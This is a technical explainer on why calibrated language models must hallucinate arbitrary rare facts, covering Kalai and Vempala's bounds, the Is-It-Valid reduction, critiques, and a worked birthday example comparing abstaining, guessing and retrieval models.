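$$g(H) \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis}(g,p) - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\eta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$. $\text{Mis}(g,p)$ is the generative miscalibration from the previous section, and the inequality holds however many bins we use to calculate it. At 99% probability, the last two terms are 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods and about $6.2/\sqrt{n}$.

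The invented lunch example had 7,000 true lunches among 70 million possible ones. Suppose people report the true lunches equally often and the corpus holds 4,850 reports. About half the lunches then go unreported, and the monofact rate is also about 50%. The last assumption fails slightly, because a report of what Alexa had on Tuesday rules out every other lunch for her that day. Kalai and Vempala allow for this by multiplying the sparsity term by $r$, a limit on how many times more likely an unseen statement can be than the average one. Here $r$ is about 2 for a typical training set. The sparsity term is then 300 × 2 × 0.0001 = 0.06 and the sampling term is 0.09, so a perfectly calibrated model would state a false lunch at least 35% of the time. In a larger world with the same proportions, the sampling term would be close to zero.

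The proof first fixes the training data, and with it the model. It then draws the truth about everything the data left open, weighting each possibility by how likely it is given the data. This reordering doesn't change any probabilities, but it makes clear that the truth about unseen statements can't have influenced the model.

Let $U$ be the set of unseen statements. If the model is perfectly calibrated, its probabilities equal the text's probabilities averaged within groups. Averaging can shift probability from unseen statements to seen ones when a group contains both. But each seen statement gains no more than the average probability of the unseen statements in its group, and the seen statements are few compared with the unseen ones. The expected leak is therefore at most $e^{-s}$, and a calibrated model gives $U$ nearly as much probability as the text does. Some of that probability may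 land on true statements by luck. Since all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and at most a fraction $e^{-s}$ of them are, the expected luck is also at most $e^{-s}$. Putting this together,

$$g(H) = g(U) - g(F \cap U) \;\ge\; p(U) - \text{Mis}(g,p) - \text{leak} - \text{luck}$$

Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average. With these two averages, it gives a bound that holds with high probability. The Good–Turing estimate then replaces the missing mass $p(U)$, which nobody can observe directly.

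No general lower bound on a calibrated model's hallucination rate could be much higher than the monofact rate, $\widehat{MF}$, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model whose rate is at most $\widehat{MF}$. With probability $\widehat{MF}$ it picks an unseen statement at random, and otherwise it picks a seen one at random. Its miscalibration is close to zero for large $n$. They admit that it's neither efficient nor a good language model, but it shows that their bound is nearly the best possible.

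The bound also applies separately to each type of fact, with slightly larger error terms. The same model can therefore have a high minimum rate of false statements about lunches and a minimum of zero for capital cities.

### Generating valid text and recognising it

Kalai and colleagues later obtained a more general bound by comparing generation with a yes-or-no task they call "Is-It-Valid", in which a model classifies items as valid or not. Half the items are samples from the training distribution, which they again assume to be free of errors, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random.

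Any language model can serve as this classifier. It accepts a text if it gives the text a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of errors, and rejects it otherwise. This is the threshold that defines $\delta$, the single-threshold gap. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid texts, $\text{err}$ is the rate at which the model generates errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its misclassification rate on the task, then

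$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's only mistakes are accepting erroneous texts. Each of these texts has probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ in the classification task, but the model generates it with probability greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice as much.

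The classifier rejects every text below the threshold, so its mistakes there are valid texts. If a fraction $p(B)$ of the training distribution lies below the threshold, these mistakes make up $p(B)/2$ of the task. The model generates texts below the threshold with total probability at least $p(B) - \delta$. Valid texts contribute at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ to that total, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has probability at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest must be errors. Adding the results for texts above and below the threshold gives the inequality.

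*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, checks the inequality against models that never make errors. Suppose a model always outputs "I don't know", and this response makes up 10% of the training text. The classifier rejects all other valid text, so its error rate is 45%, and twice that is 90%. The model's $\delta$ is also 90%, since it outputs "I don't know" 100% of the time instead of 10%. The two terms cancel, so the inequality correctly allows an error rate of zero.

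A model that repeats random statements from its training data never errs either. Horokh and Rizzo find that its $\delta$ is zero, but this is true only if the training data contains every valid statement. If it doesn't, the model gives a total probability of 1 to statements that make up only part of the text. As long as there are more errors than training statements, $\delta$ equals the missing mass, so avoiding errors makes this model less well-calibrated too.

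#### Adding prompts and abstentions

The later version of the 2024 bound adds prompts and the option of declining to answer. It replaces the ratio of valid to erroneous texts with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt. "I don't know" counts as a valid response to every prompt.

Kalai and colleagues then apply the reduction to arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set such as the 365 days of the year. In the training text, writers answer a given question correctly at some fixed rate and otherwise say that they don't know. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the fraction of the $N$ training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once, so abstentions don't count towards it. With at least 99% probability,

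$$\text{err} + \delta \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{6\ln(300N)}{\sqrt{N}} - \frac{2}{m}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 if all the questions are about birthdays.

The training data holds no information about the answer to a question it never answers, so the main step in the proof can again treat the correct date as chosen after training. If the classifier accepts a particular date, it is wrong with probability 364/365, but each wrong date carries only 1/364 of the weight that the task gives to errors on that question. If it rejects the date, it is wrong with probability 1/365, but the correct date carries all the weight given to valid answers. The expected weighted error is the same either way, so the classifier gets half of the task on such questions wrong on average, however it classifies the 365 dates. Doubling this half gives the missing mass,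 which the singleton rate estimates.

There is a matching upper bound here as well. The supplement by Kalai and colleagues describes a model that memorises every answer in the training data. On a question with no answer there, it abstains as often as writers do and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its $\delta$ is exactly zero, and with 99% probability

$$\text{err} \;\le\; \frac{M}{M+1}\,\text{sr} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}$$

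where $M$ is the largest number of wrong answers to any question.

Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Error terms can noticeably lower this bound. With a million training examples, the lower bound for a calibrated model is only about 8%. With 100 million, it is 18%, and the memorising model errs at most about 20% of the time.

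#### Errors that come from a poor model

The reduction also applies to facts that aren't arbitrary. A model that represents a subject badly will misclassify texts about it, and the inequality then implies that a calibrated model generates errors on that subject. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. The question contained all the information needed, but the model processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes its letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and answered correctly.

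When every question has exactly one valid response and abstaining is not allowed, as in a standard multiple-choice exam, the calibration term disappears. With $C$ choices per question,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}$$

where $\text{opt}$ is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same family can achieve, using any threshold. Giving up calibration can't get a model below this rate, because it has no safe response to move its probability to.

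### Why pretraining makes the gap small

These bounds are useful only if trained models are reasonably well calibrated to text. As the previous section showed, multiplying the probabilities above the threshold by a factor $s$ changes the cross-entropy at a rate equal to $\delta$. Any model that can represent such rescalings therefore has $\delta = 0$ at a minimum of the loss.

We can also work out how much a model gains by closing the gap. The best value of $s$ is the one that makes the model's share of text above the threshold equal to the true share, and the loss then falls by

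$$p(T)\log\frac{p(T)}{\hat{p}(T)} + \bigl(1-p(T)\bigr)\log\frac{1-p(T)}{1-\hat{p}(T)}$$

where $T$ is the set of texts above the threshold. In natural logs this is always at least $2\delta^2$. Suppose 90% of the model's output but only 70% of real text is in $T$. The best $s$ is then 0.26, and using it saves 0.22 bits per document. That's a real saving, but for a document of 1,000 tokens it is only 0.0002 bits per token. The argument holds at an exact minimum. For a real training run that stops short of one, it gives a reason to expect a small $\delta$, not a guarantee.

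Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, study the same idea for yes-or-no predictions. They take a predictor and ask how much its loss would fall if we adjusted its probabilities with a simple function, for example by changing every 80% to 75% and making similar changes nearby. They call the largest possible fall the post-processing gap. For squared error they prove that

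$$\text{smCE}^2 \;\le\; \text{post-processing gap} \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}$$

The smooth calibration error (smCE) resembles ECE but doesn't jump when predictions change slightly. If no simple adjustment can lower the squared error by more than 0.0001, smCE is at most 0.01. Conversely, such adjustments can improve a well-calibrated predictor only slightly. Similar bounds hold for cross-entropy.

Minimising a proper loss does not always produce calibration, and Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample. Half the data points have label 0 and lie evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have label 1 and lie evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, so its probabilities are badly off. Predicting 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated,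 but logistic regression moves away from that because doing so lowers the loss. It stays miscalibrated because it can't make the adjustment that would fix its calibration.

Large neural networks can usually represent such adjustments, since a few extra layers are enough. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why modern networks are often calibrated without special effort, though they call their explanation of how training finds the adjustments informal and speculative. Their account also fits the poor calibration of an earlier generation of image classifiers. Those networks fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so minimizing the training loss did not come close to minimizing the loss on new images. Language models train on so much text that the two losses nearly coincide.

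Kalai and colleagues overstate this work when they cite it as formal proof that minimising cross-entropy leads to calibration. The theorems assume that no simple adjustment would help, and they concern yes-or-no labels instead of whole documents. Kalai and Vempala were more careful in 2024, when they noted that related results by some of the same researchers used a different architecture and a different notion of calibration. The derivative argument applies more directly to language models, but it covers only $\delta$, a much weaker condition than the one in the 2024 bound.

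### Why adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough

Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more training text in which people admit ignorance wouldn't resolve most hallucinations, even if the text were also free of errors. The memorising model from the matching upper bound shows why. When the corpus doesn't answer a question, that model abstains as often as writers do. If writers asked about a certain person's birthday say "I don't know" 30% of the time, the calibrated model does too, and it makes up a date the other 70%.

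Writers abstain when they don't know something, but whether they know it has little to do with whether the answer is in a particular training set. For example, a person's friends all know that person's birthday and state it confidently. A model that has seen none of their statements will state a birthday just as confidently, even though it doesn't know the date.

Replacing answers with abstentions also leaves the model with fewer answers to learn from. Suppose there are as many training examples as questions, all questions are equally common, and every example gives an answer. By chance, about 37% of the questions never come up, and a calibrated model gets nearly all of those wrong. Replacing a random half of the answers with "I don't know" raises the share of questions without an answer to 61%. The model guesses on half of these, so its error rate falls only from about 37% to 30%.

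If the abstentions fell on exactly the questions that the training data doesn't otherwise answer, a model could match the text perfectly and never guess. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it fixes how often writers abstain on each question before drawing the training data. To write such text, a developer would first have to find out which questions the model can't answer correctly. The model would then be calibrated to the new text, but its probabilities would differ from those of the text that people wrote on their own.

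### What the bounds cover

Both theorems give minimum error rates for certain kinds of statement, but for many other kinds the minimum is zero. Most country capitals appear many times in any large corpus, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get capitals wrong. The same is true of the birthdays of famous people such as Einstein. For systematic facts like arithmetic, Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate.

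Rarity does not easily explain why models have often invented references to books and articles. Authors publicise their work on web pages, CVs and publication servers, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala therefore attribute invented references to another cause, perhaps a model's limited capacity to store so many titles. If they are right, letting the model look up references in a database could help even when the database contains nothing beyond the training data.

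The bounds leave out other sources of error. Real training text contains falsehoods for models to copy, users ask questions unlike anything in the corpus, and some problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise error rates above the minimum.

Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but its $\delta$ is large. They also think a model can avoid hallucinating without perfect knowledge. In their summary for OpenAI, they write that no model will ever be 100% accurate because some questions have no available answer, but a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

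The 2024 inequality also doesn't guarantee that a model hallucinates less when it loses calibration. If the monofact rate is 20% and miscalibration is 50%, the lower bound on the hallucination rate is −30%, which rules out no possible rate. The model could always abstain or always give the same false date.

### Criticisms and replies

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that calibration is not the property that matters most. They keep the assumptions that facts are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and look at the innovation rate, which is the total probability $g(U)$ that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If the set of facts has at most $K$ members, then with probability at least $1-\eta$,

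$$g(H) \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right)$$

If one in every 10,000 unseen statements is true, then with 99% probability, at least 99% of the new statements a model generates are false. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated. A model can spread its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of which are false, or concentrate it on a few, which are almost certainly false too. In this setting, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only if it never generates new statements.

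This refines the 2024 theorem. Calibration matters because it forces a model to generate statements that were not in its training data whenever that data is incomplete. Giving up calibration reduces hallucination only if it takes probability away from these unseen statements. Moving probability from one unseen statement to another does not help, nor does changing how often the model repeats each known fact. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' claim that a model can avoid hallucination by abstaining, because answering "I don't know" makes no new claim about the world.

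Das and Srivastava also point out that the 2024 result depends heavily on the assumption that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies. Without it, the sparsity term grows with the number of training documents, and the bound becomes empty once $n$ exceeds roughly $|U|/K$, so it no longer rules out eliminating hallucination with a large enough corpus. Das and Srivastava prove a bound that doesn't need the assumption and doesn't weaken as the corpus grows, but it divides the missing mass by $K+1$. With thousands of facts, the guaranteed hallucination rate is close to zero. Their bound in terms of the innovation rate is much more useful, and a developer with access to the training data can estimate that rate by sampling.

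They also object that the 2024 framework defines a fact as any statement that has some chance of appearing in the text. A model trained on documents drawn from Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it stated something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it was true. Kalai and Vempala had anticipated this objection. They write that the set of facts could be defined separately from the text, which would require extra notation but wouldn't change the results.

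Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, considered treating the bound as an equation and estimating how strongly each term affects hallucination. They drew only qualitative conclusions because the coefficients varied so much with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

Kalai and Vempala list weaknesses in their analysis. Real facts overlap, so learning that Alexa had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria also tells you that she has been there. People are often predictable, so a model that learns someone's habits may guess that person's lunch correctly. With many such people, the factor $r$ would be too large for the bound to be informative. Kalai and Vempala also concede that real documents, which each state many facts, might make models less likely to hallucinate than the theory implies. Kalai and colleagues usually argue that a messier world would only increase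 the error rate, but in these cases it could reduce the rate.

### Avoiding invalid output by giving up breadth

Another line of theory reaches a similar trade-off without using probabilities. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a program that is given only valid strings from an unknown language and gets no feedback on its mistakes. E. M. Gold had already shown that such a program can't, in general, identify the language. As Das and Srivastava recount, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still eventually generate new strings that are all valid.

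An invented example shows how both results can be true. The unknown set is either all the integers or all the integers from some negative number upwards, and its members appear one at a time in any order. Suppose the lowest number so far is −50. The set might stop there, or at −51, or have no lowest number, and no finite number of examples can show which. But the program can always generate a new valid number by naming a positive integer larger than any that has appeared.

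The drawback is that the program never outputs a negative number it hasn't seen. For example, −51 would be valid if the set contained all the integers but invalid if the set stopped at −50. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas studied this trade-off in a 2025 paper on hallucination and mode collapse, a model's failure to produce the full range of valid outputs. Kalai and colleagues summarise the two papers as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid output or lose breadth.

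These results don't conflict with the bounds for arbitrary facts. The program in the example is safe because every set on the list contains all the positive integers, so some unseen answers are certain to be valid, whereas there is no similar guarantee about an unseen birthday. The results also assume unlimited examples, so they don't provide an error rate for a model trained on a finite corpus.

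Lost breadth counts as generative miscalibration once we attach probabilities to the example. Suppose the set contains all the integers and 10% of the numbers people write are below −50. The cautious program gives those numbers zero probability, so its miscalibration is at least 0.1, even though every number it produces is valid.

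## A worked example: one unknown birthday and five models

The bounds in the previous section apply to whole training sets. For a single question, we can calculate everything exactly and see which kinds of miscalibration reduce false answers.

Suppose Alexa Wilkins was born on 20 May. When her birthday comes up in the reference text, writers give the correct date 90% of the time and say "I don't know" the other 10%. The training data contains none of these answers, so it gives a model no evidence for one date over another. With only one wording per date, the 365 dates and "I don't know" make 366 possible responses. Only "20 May" and "I don't know" are valid, and the other 364 are false.

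Here are five models that might face this question:

- The calibrated predictor gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.1 and spreads the other 0.9 evenly over the 365 dates.
- The abstainer gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.99 and spreads 0.01 evenly over the dates.
- The confident guesser gives 1 January a probability of 0.89, "I don't know" 0.1, and the other 364 dates 0.01 between them.
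- The retrieval model has looked the date up. It gives 20 May a probability of 0.89, "I don't know" 0.1, and the other 364 dates 0.01 between them.
- The filtered predictor is the calibrated predictor with a rule added to its output. The program states a date only if the model gives that date a probability above one half, and otherwise says "I don't know".

| Model | False-answer rate | Log loss (nats) | $\delta$ |
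|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated predictor | 0.90 | 5.63 | 0 |
| Abstainer | 0.01 | 9.46 | 0.89 |
| Confident guesser | 0.90 | 9.68 | 0.89 |
| Retrieval model | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Filtered predictor | 0 | 5.63 before the rule, infinite after it | 0 before the rule, 0.90 after it |

The losses use natural logs, so they are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The calibrated predictor gives each date a probability of 0.9/365, or about 0.0025, so its loss is

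$$-0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{365} - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 5.40 + 0.23 = 5.63$$

The threshold for $\delta$ is 1/364, or about 0.0027. The calibrated predictor gives each date a slightly lower probability, so "I don't know" is the only response above the threshold. The model and the writers both give it 10%, so $\delta$ is zero. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model built this way has no gap at any other threshold. Here, all the dates have the same probability, so any threshold includes all of them or none, and the model's total probability matches the writers' in both cases.

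For the abstainer, "I don't know" is also the only response above the threshold, but the model gives it a probability of 0.99 and writers give it 0.1. For the confident guesser, 1 January and "I don't know" are both above the threshold, and the model gives them a total probability of 0.99. Writers never answer 1 January, so their total for the two is 0.1. The stricter measure, $\text{Mis}_\infty$, equals $\delta$ for every model in the table.

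### Where the loss comes from

Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.33 nats here, because nobody can tell in advance whether a particular writer will give the date or say "I don't know". The calibrated predictor's loss is higher by 0.9 × ln 365, or 5.31 nats, because it doesn't know which of the 365 dates is right. Its entire loss is refinement loss, and none of it is calibration loss.

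The abstainer and the confident guesser have no more information about the birthday than the calibrated predictor, so all three have practically the same refinement part. Miscalibration adds 3.82 nats for the abstainer and 4.05 for the guesser. Only the retrieval model reduces the refinement part, from 5.63 nats to 0.33, and miscalibration adds just 0.01.

Other models fall between the calibrated predictor and the abstainer. Suppose a model spreads a total probability $a$ evenly over the dates and gives the rest to "I don't know". Its false-answer rate is $364a/365$ and its calibration error $\delta$ is $|0.9 - a|$. Lowering $a$ from 0.9 raises $\delta$ by about one percentage point for each percentage point cut from the false-answer rate. The loss rises slowly at first and then steeply. Halving the false answers, from 90% to 45%, adds 0.45 nats to the loss, while cutting them from 90% to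 1% adds 3.82.

### Equal miscalibration, ninety times as many false answers

The general lower bound from the previous section is that the false-answer rate is at least twice the misclassification rate, minus $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, minus $\delta$. With two valid responses and 364 false ones, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is about 0.0055. The calibrated predictor and the abstainer both reject the true date and accept no false one, so twice their misclassification rate is 0.9. The confident guesser also wrongly accepts 1 January, which raises this value slightly.

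| Model | Twice the misclassification rate | $\delta$ | Lower bound | Actual false-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated predictor | 0.9000 | 0 | 0.8945 | 0.8975 |
| Abstainer | 0.9000 | 0.89 | 0.0045 | 0.0100 |
| Confident guesser | 0.9027 | 0.89 | 0.0073 | 0.9000 |

The bound is very tight for the calibrated predictor and close for the abstainer, but almost useless for the confident guesser. With a $\delta$ of 0.89, the bound permits a false-answer rate below 1%, but the guesser's actual rate is 90%.

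A model that doesn't have the fact must be miscalibrated to have a low false-answer rate, but miscalibration doesn't guarantee one. The abstainer and the confident guesser are equally miscalibrated, yet the guesser gives 90 times as many false answers. The abstainer moved probability from the dates to "I don't know", which is always valid. The guesser moved it from 364 dates to the one remaining date, which was no more likely to be right than the others. Unlike calibration, Das and Srivastava's innovation rate, the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, distinguishes the two models. It is 0.01 for the abstainer and 0.90 for both the guesser and the calibrated predictor.

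The same thing happens in real models, in a less extreme form. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned small models on invented biographies and deliberately miscalibrated them by repeating a small share of the examples. When they did this late in training, hallucination fell in two T5 models, by roughly 40% in the smaller one, but rose in two GPT-2 models. They conclude that the size of the miscalibration matters less than which statements gain probability and which lose it.

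### Accurate probabilities, false statements

As with the invented lunches in the first section, the calibrated predictor's probabilities are accurate about the world as well as the text. It gives any date it names a probability of 1 in 365. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, about 1 in 365 of the dates it names will be correct over many people whose birthdays it has never seen.

The falsehood comes from the sampling step, in which the program draws one date and outputs it as a fact. Including the confidence in the output would fix this, but Kalai and colleagues point out how odd it would sound: "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

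Judged against the truth, the abstainer and the confident guesser are no longer equally miscalibrated, because only the guesser is overconfident when it names a date. The abstainer rarely names one, and when it does, its confidence in that date is 1 in 365, which matches its chance of being right. When the guesser names a date, its confidence in 1 January is 99%, but if it does this for everyone whose birthday it doesn't know, it will be right about 0.3% of the time.

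The difference matters once a developer adds a rule to the output. The filtered predictor gives no false answers, although the model inside it is unchanged. The rule works because the model correctly gives every date a low probability. The same rule makes the confident guesser output "1 January" every time, which raises its false-answer rate from 90% to 100%. It makes the retrieval model output "20 May" every time.

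Kalai and colleagues tested a practical rule of this kind that doesn't need the model's probabilities. The program prompts the model with the same question twice, then prompts it to judge whether the two answers are consistent. The program gives the first answer if they are and abstains otherwise. Two draws from the calibrated predictor agree on a date only 0.22% of the time (0.9²/365), so this rule would cut its false answers from 90% to about 0.22%. The confident guesser would still answer "1 January" 79% of the time.

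On SimpleQA, the rule cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions and Grok 4's from 47% to 15%. Correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. The birthday example doesn't show this drop because the calibrated predictor had almost no correct dates to lose.

Even the choice between sampling and always taking the most likely option can determine whether a model hallucinates. The calibrated predictor's most likely full response is "I don't know", with probability 0.1, compared with 0.0025 for each date. A program that always chose the most likely full response would therefore never give a false answer. But programs usually choose one token at a time. Suppose every answer with a date started with "She was born on". Those opening words would have a probability of 0.9, so a program that always takes the most likely next token would choose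 them and then have to give a date.

Anyone reporting a calibration result should therefore specify whether it describes a model or a whole system. An auditor who reads the probabilities inside the filtered predictor will find a $\delta$ of zero, while one who treats the whole program as the model and measures its outputs will find a $\delta$ of 0.90 and an infinite log loss, because the program never gives the date that writers give 90% of the time. Both results are correct, and neither shows that the program misleads anyone.

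### Looking the date up

The retrieval model has few false answers, low loss and a small $\delta$. It avoids the trade-off because retrieval supplies the missing fact. It accepts both valid responses and rejects all the false ones, so its misclassification rate is zero and the bound sets no minimum on its false answers.

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built models that work much like this in *Co-LMLM*. When one of their models needs a fact, it produces a special marker. The program uses the model's internal state at the marker to search a database and inserts the closest entry into the text, then the model continues writing. The training loss skips the facts, so the model learns when to look up a fact but isn't rewarded for memorising it.

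Feldman and colleagues found that their models had lower perplexity and higher factual precision than standard models of the same size trained on the same text. The larger version, with only 360 million parameters, did about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. An earlier design, described in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), also had lower perplexity than standard models at every size tested. Perplexity and precision correspond to the loss and false-answer columns of the first table, but neither measures $\delta$, so the agreement with the example is only partial.

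In the main comparison, the database came from the same Wikipedia text that both kinds of model trained on, so the gain came from storing facts more reliably, not from having more of them. This supports Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that a database built only from the training data could still help. Such a database wouldn't help with Alexa's birthday, which isn't in the training data and would have to come from another source.

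Extra text helps only if it adds information. *From Retrieval to Generation* (2025) tested this on WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. Passages retrieved by search lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 20.0 to 16.56, but passages generated by a model raised it to 24.91.

#### When the search goes wrong

The confident guesser and the retrieval model assign the same set of probabilities and differ only in which date gets 0.89. If the search returns a page about a different Alexa Wilkins, born on 1 January, and the retrieval model relies on it, its probabilities become identical to the confident guesser's.

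Suppose the search finds the right page for a fraction $r$ of people and a wrong one for the rest, and the model relies on whichever page it gets. At $r = 0.9$, about 10% of responses are false and the average loss is 1.27 nats. Both are still far lower than for the calibrated predictor. But when $r$ is below 0.43, the average loss is higher than with no search. For calibration, the model's confidence in the retrieved dates also has to match how often they are correct. Given that it names a date, it assigns 99% probability to the retrieved one, so $\delta$ is zero when about 99% of the retrieved dates are correct.

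Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, measured how retrieved documents affect a Llama model's Brier score. They estimated the model's confidence from the agreement among 16 sampled answers to each question. On a set of English questions, the score was 0.127 without any documents. It improved to 0.026 with one relevant document among ten, and worsened to 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones. Some of the improvement with the relevant document comes from greater knowledge, because the Brier score includes refinement as well as calibration.

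When given only irrelevant documents, the models were strongly overconfident in the answers they gave and refused more often, including on questions they could have answered correctly without documents. Retrieval can therefore cause both unnecessary abstention and false answers. *NOVA* (2026) likewise found that contradictory or irrelevant documents made models overstate their confidence even more.

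Some searches also find nothing, because many people's birthdays aren't published anywhere. The model then has to guess or abstain, so it faces the original trade-off again. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing after a failed search.

### Why perplexity hides the difference

Replacing the calibrated predictor with the abstainer raises the loss on this question by 3.82 nats, a large increase. But if a question like this comes up only once in every 1,000 tokens and the two models are identical everywhere else, the average loss rises by 0.0038 nats per token. Perplexity rises by about 0.4%, for example from 10.00 to 10.04, and the false-answer rate on these questions falls from 90% to 1%.

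The confident guesser also raises perplexity by about 0.4%, without reducing false answers. Someone who saw only the overall perplexity could not tell the two models apart, and might not notice either increase, since a tiny improvement on the other 999 tokens would cancel it. Even the retrieval model, whose loss on this question is almost as low as possible, would lower overall perplexity by only 0.5%. The much larger drop for GPT-2 XL was possible because retrieved passages can help predict many of the words in an article, not just an occasional date.

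## Concentrating probability on well-supported answers

In the birthday example, no date had better support than any other, so moving probability onto one of them did not help. Usually a model has some evidence. For example, one answer may have appeared ten times in its training data and each alternative only once. Several methods move probability from the many unlikely continuations, known as the tail of the distribution, to those that are already more probable. This helps when the answers that gain probability are true more often than the ones that lose it.

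### Repeating some of the training examples

The simplest of these methods is to repeat a small share of the training examples. An invented corpus with two equally common facts illustrates how this works: film A is a drama from 1994, and film B is a drama from 2001. A bigram model predicts each word from only the one before it, so after "drama" it gives each year a 50% probability, regardless of which film the sentence is about. It generates all four combinations of film and year equally often, and half of them are false. But it is perfectly calibrated in the generative sense, because it gives each of the four statements a probability of 0.25, which is also their average frequency in the text.

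Now we add extra copies of the fact about film A:

| Extra copies | False statements | Generative miscalibration | Log loss on the original text (bits) | Share of output giving the true fact about B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 1 | 44% | 0.44 | 2.17 | 11% |
| 10 | 15% | 0.49 | 3.71 | 0.7% |

The model makes fewer false statements because it rarely mentions film B. Repeating both facts ten times would change nothing, since the proportions would stay the same.

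*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which Miao and Kearns published in *PNAS* in February 2026, tests this on real film data. Each fact lists an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Miao and Kearns drew the number of copies of each fact from heavy-tailed distributions, which let them set the monofact rate. They trained each bigram model on 10,000 sampled statements and had it generate 10,000 more. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%.

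Miscalibration also rose with the monofact rate, so without intervention the worse-calibrated models hallucinated more. This is compatible with the theorem, which only sets a minimum hallucination rate for a given monofact rate and miscalibration. Data with many rare facts is harder to learn, so both miscalibration and hallucination increase.

To separate the effect of miscalibration from that of the monofact rate, Miao and Kearns held the monofact rate fixed and added one extra count for every word pair in a chosen subset of the statements. In a corpus of 5,000 statements, doing this for 312 of them raised miscalibration and, in some cases, halved hallucination. The effect was largest where the monofact rate was high, and it disappeared as the subset grew to include the whole corpus.

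#### Synthetic biographies

In their second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 fictional biographies with seven attributes each, such as birth date, college and employer, in four wordings. They fine-tuned two T5 and two GPT-2 models on samples with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. They measured hallucination in biographies the models generated freely. They measured inaccuracy by giving a model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "'s birthday is", and checking its most likely completion.

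The main result comes from T5-Small at a monofact rate of about 28%. Two-thirds of the way through training, Miao and Kearns began repeating 5% of the examples ten times. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high. Accuracy on the prompted completions rose slightly at first, then settled near its earlier level. A model that continued ordinary training kept getting more accurate, but its hallucination rate stayed higher. The article's claim that repetition doesn't sacrifice accuracy is therefore true relative to the model's accuracy just before the repetition began, but the model ended up less accurate than one trained normally to the end.

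The timing mattered, and in opposite ways for the two designs:

| Models | Repetition late in training | Repetition early in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Hallucination fell | Little change | Little change |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | Hallucination rose | Hallucination fell by 8–10% | Little change |

T5 processes the input with one network and produces the output with another, whereas GPT-2 uses a single network for both. Miao and Kearns suggest that this difference explains the reversal, but they didn't test that. Most chat models share GPT-2's design, so the 8–10% figure is probably the better guide to them, if results from such small models carry over at all.

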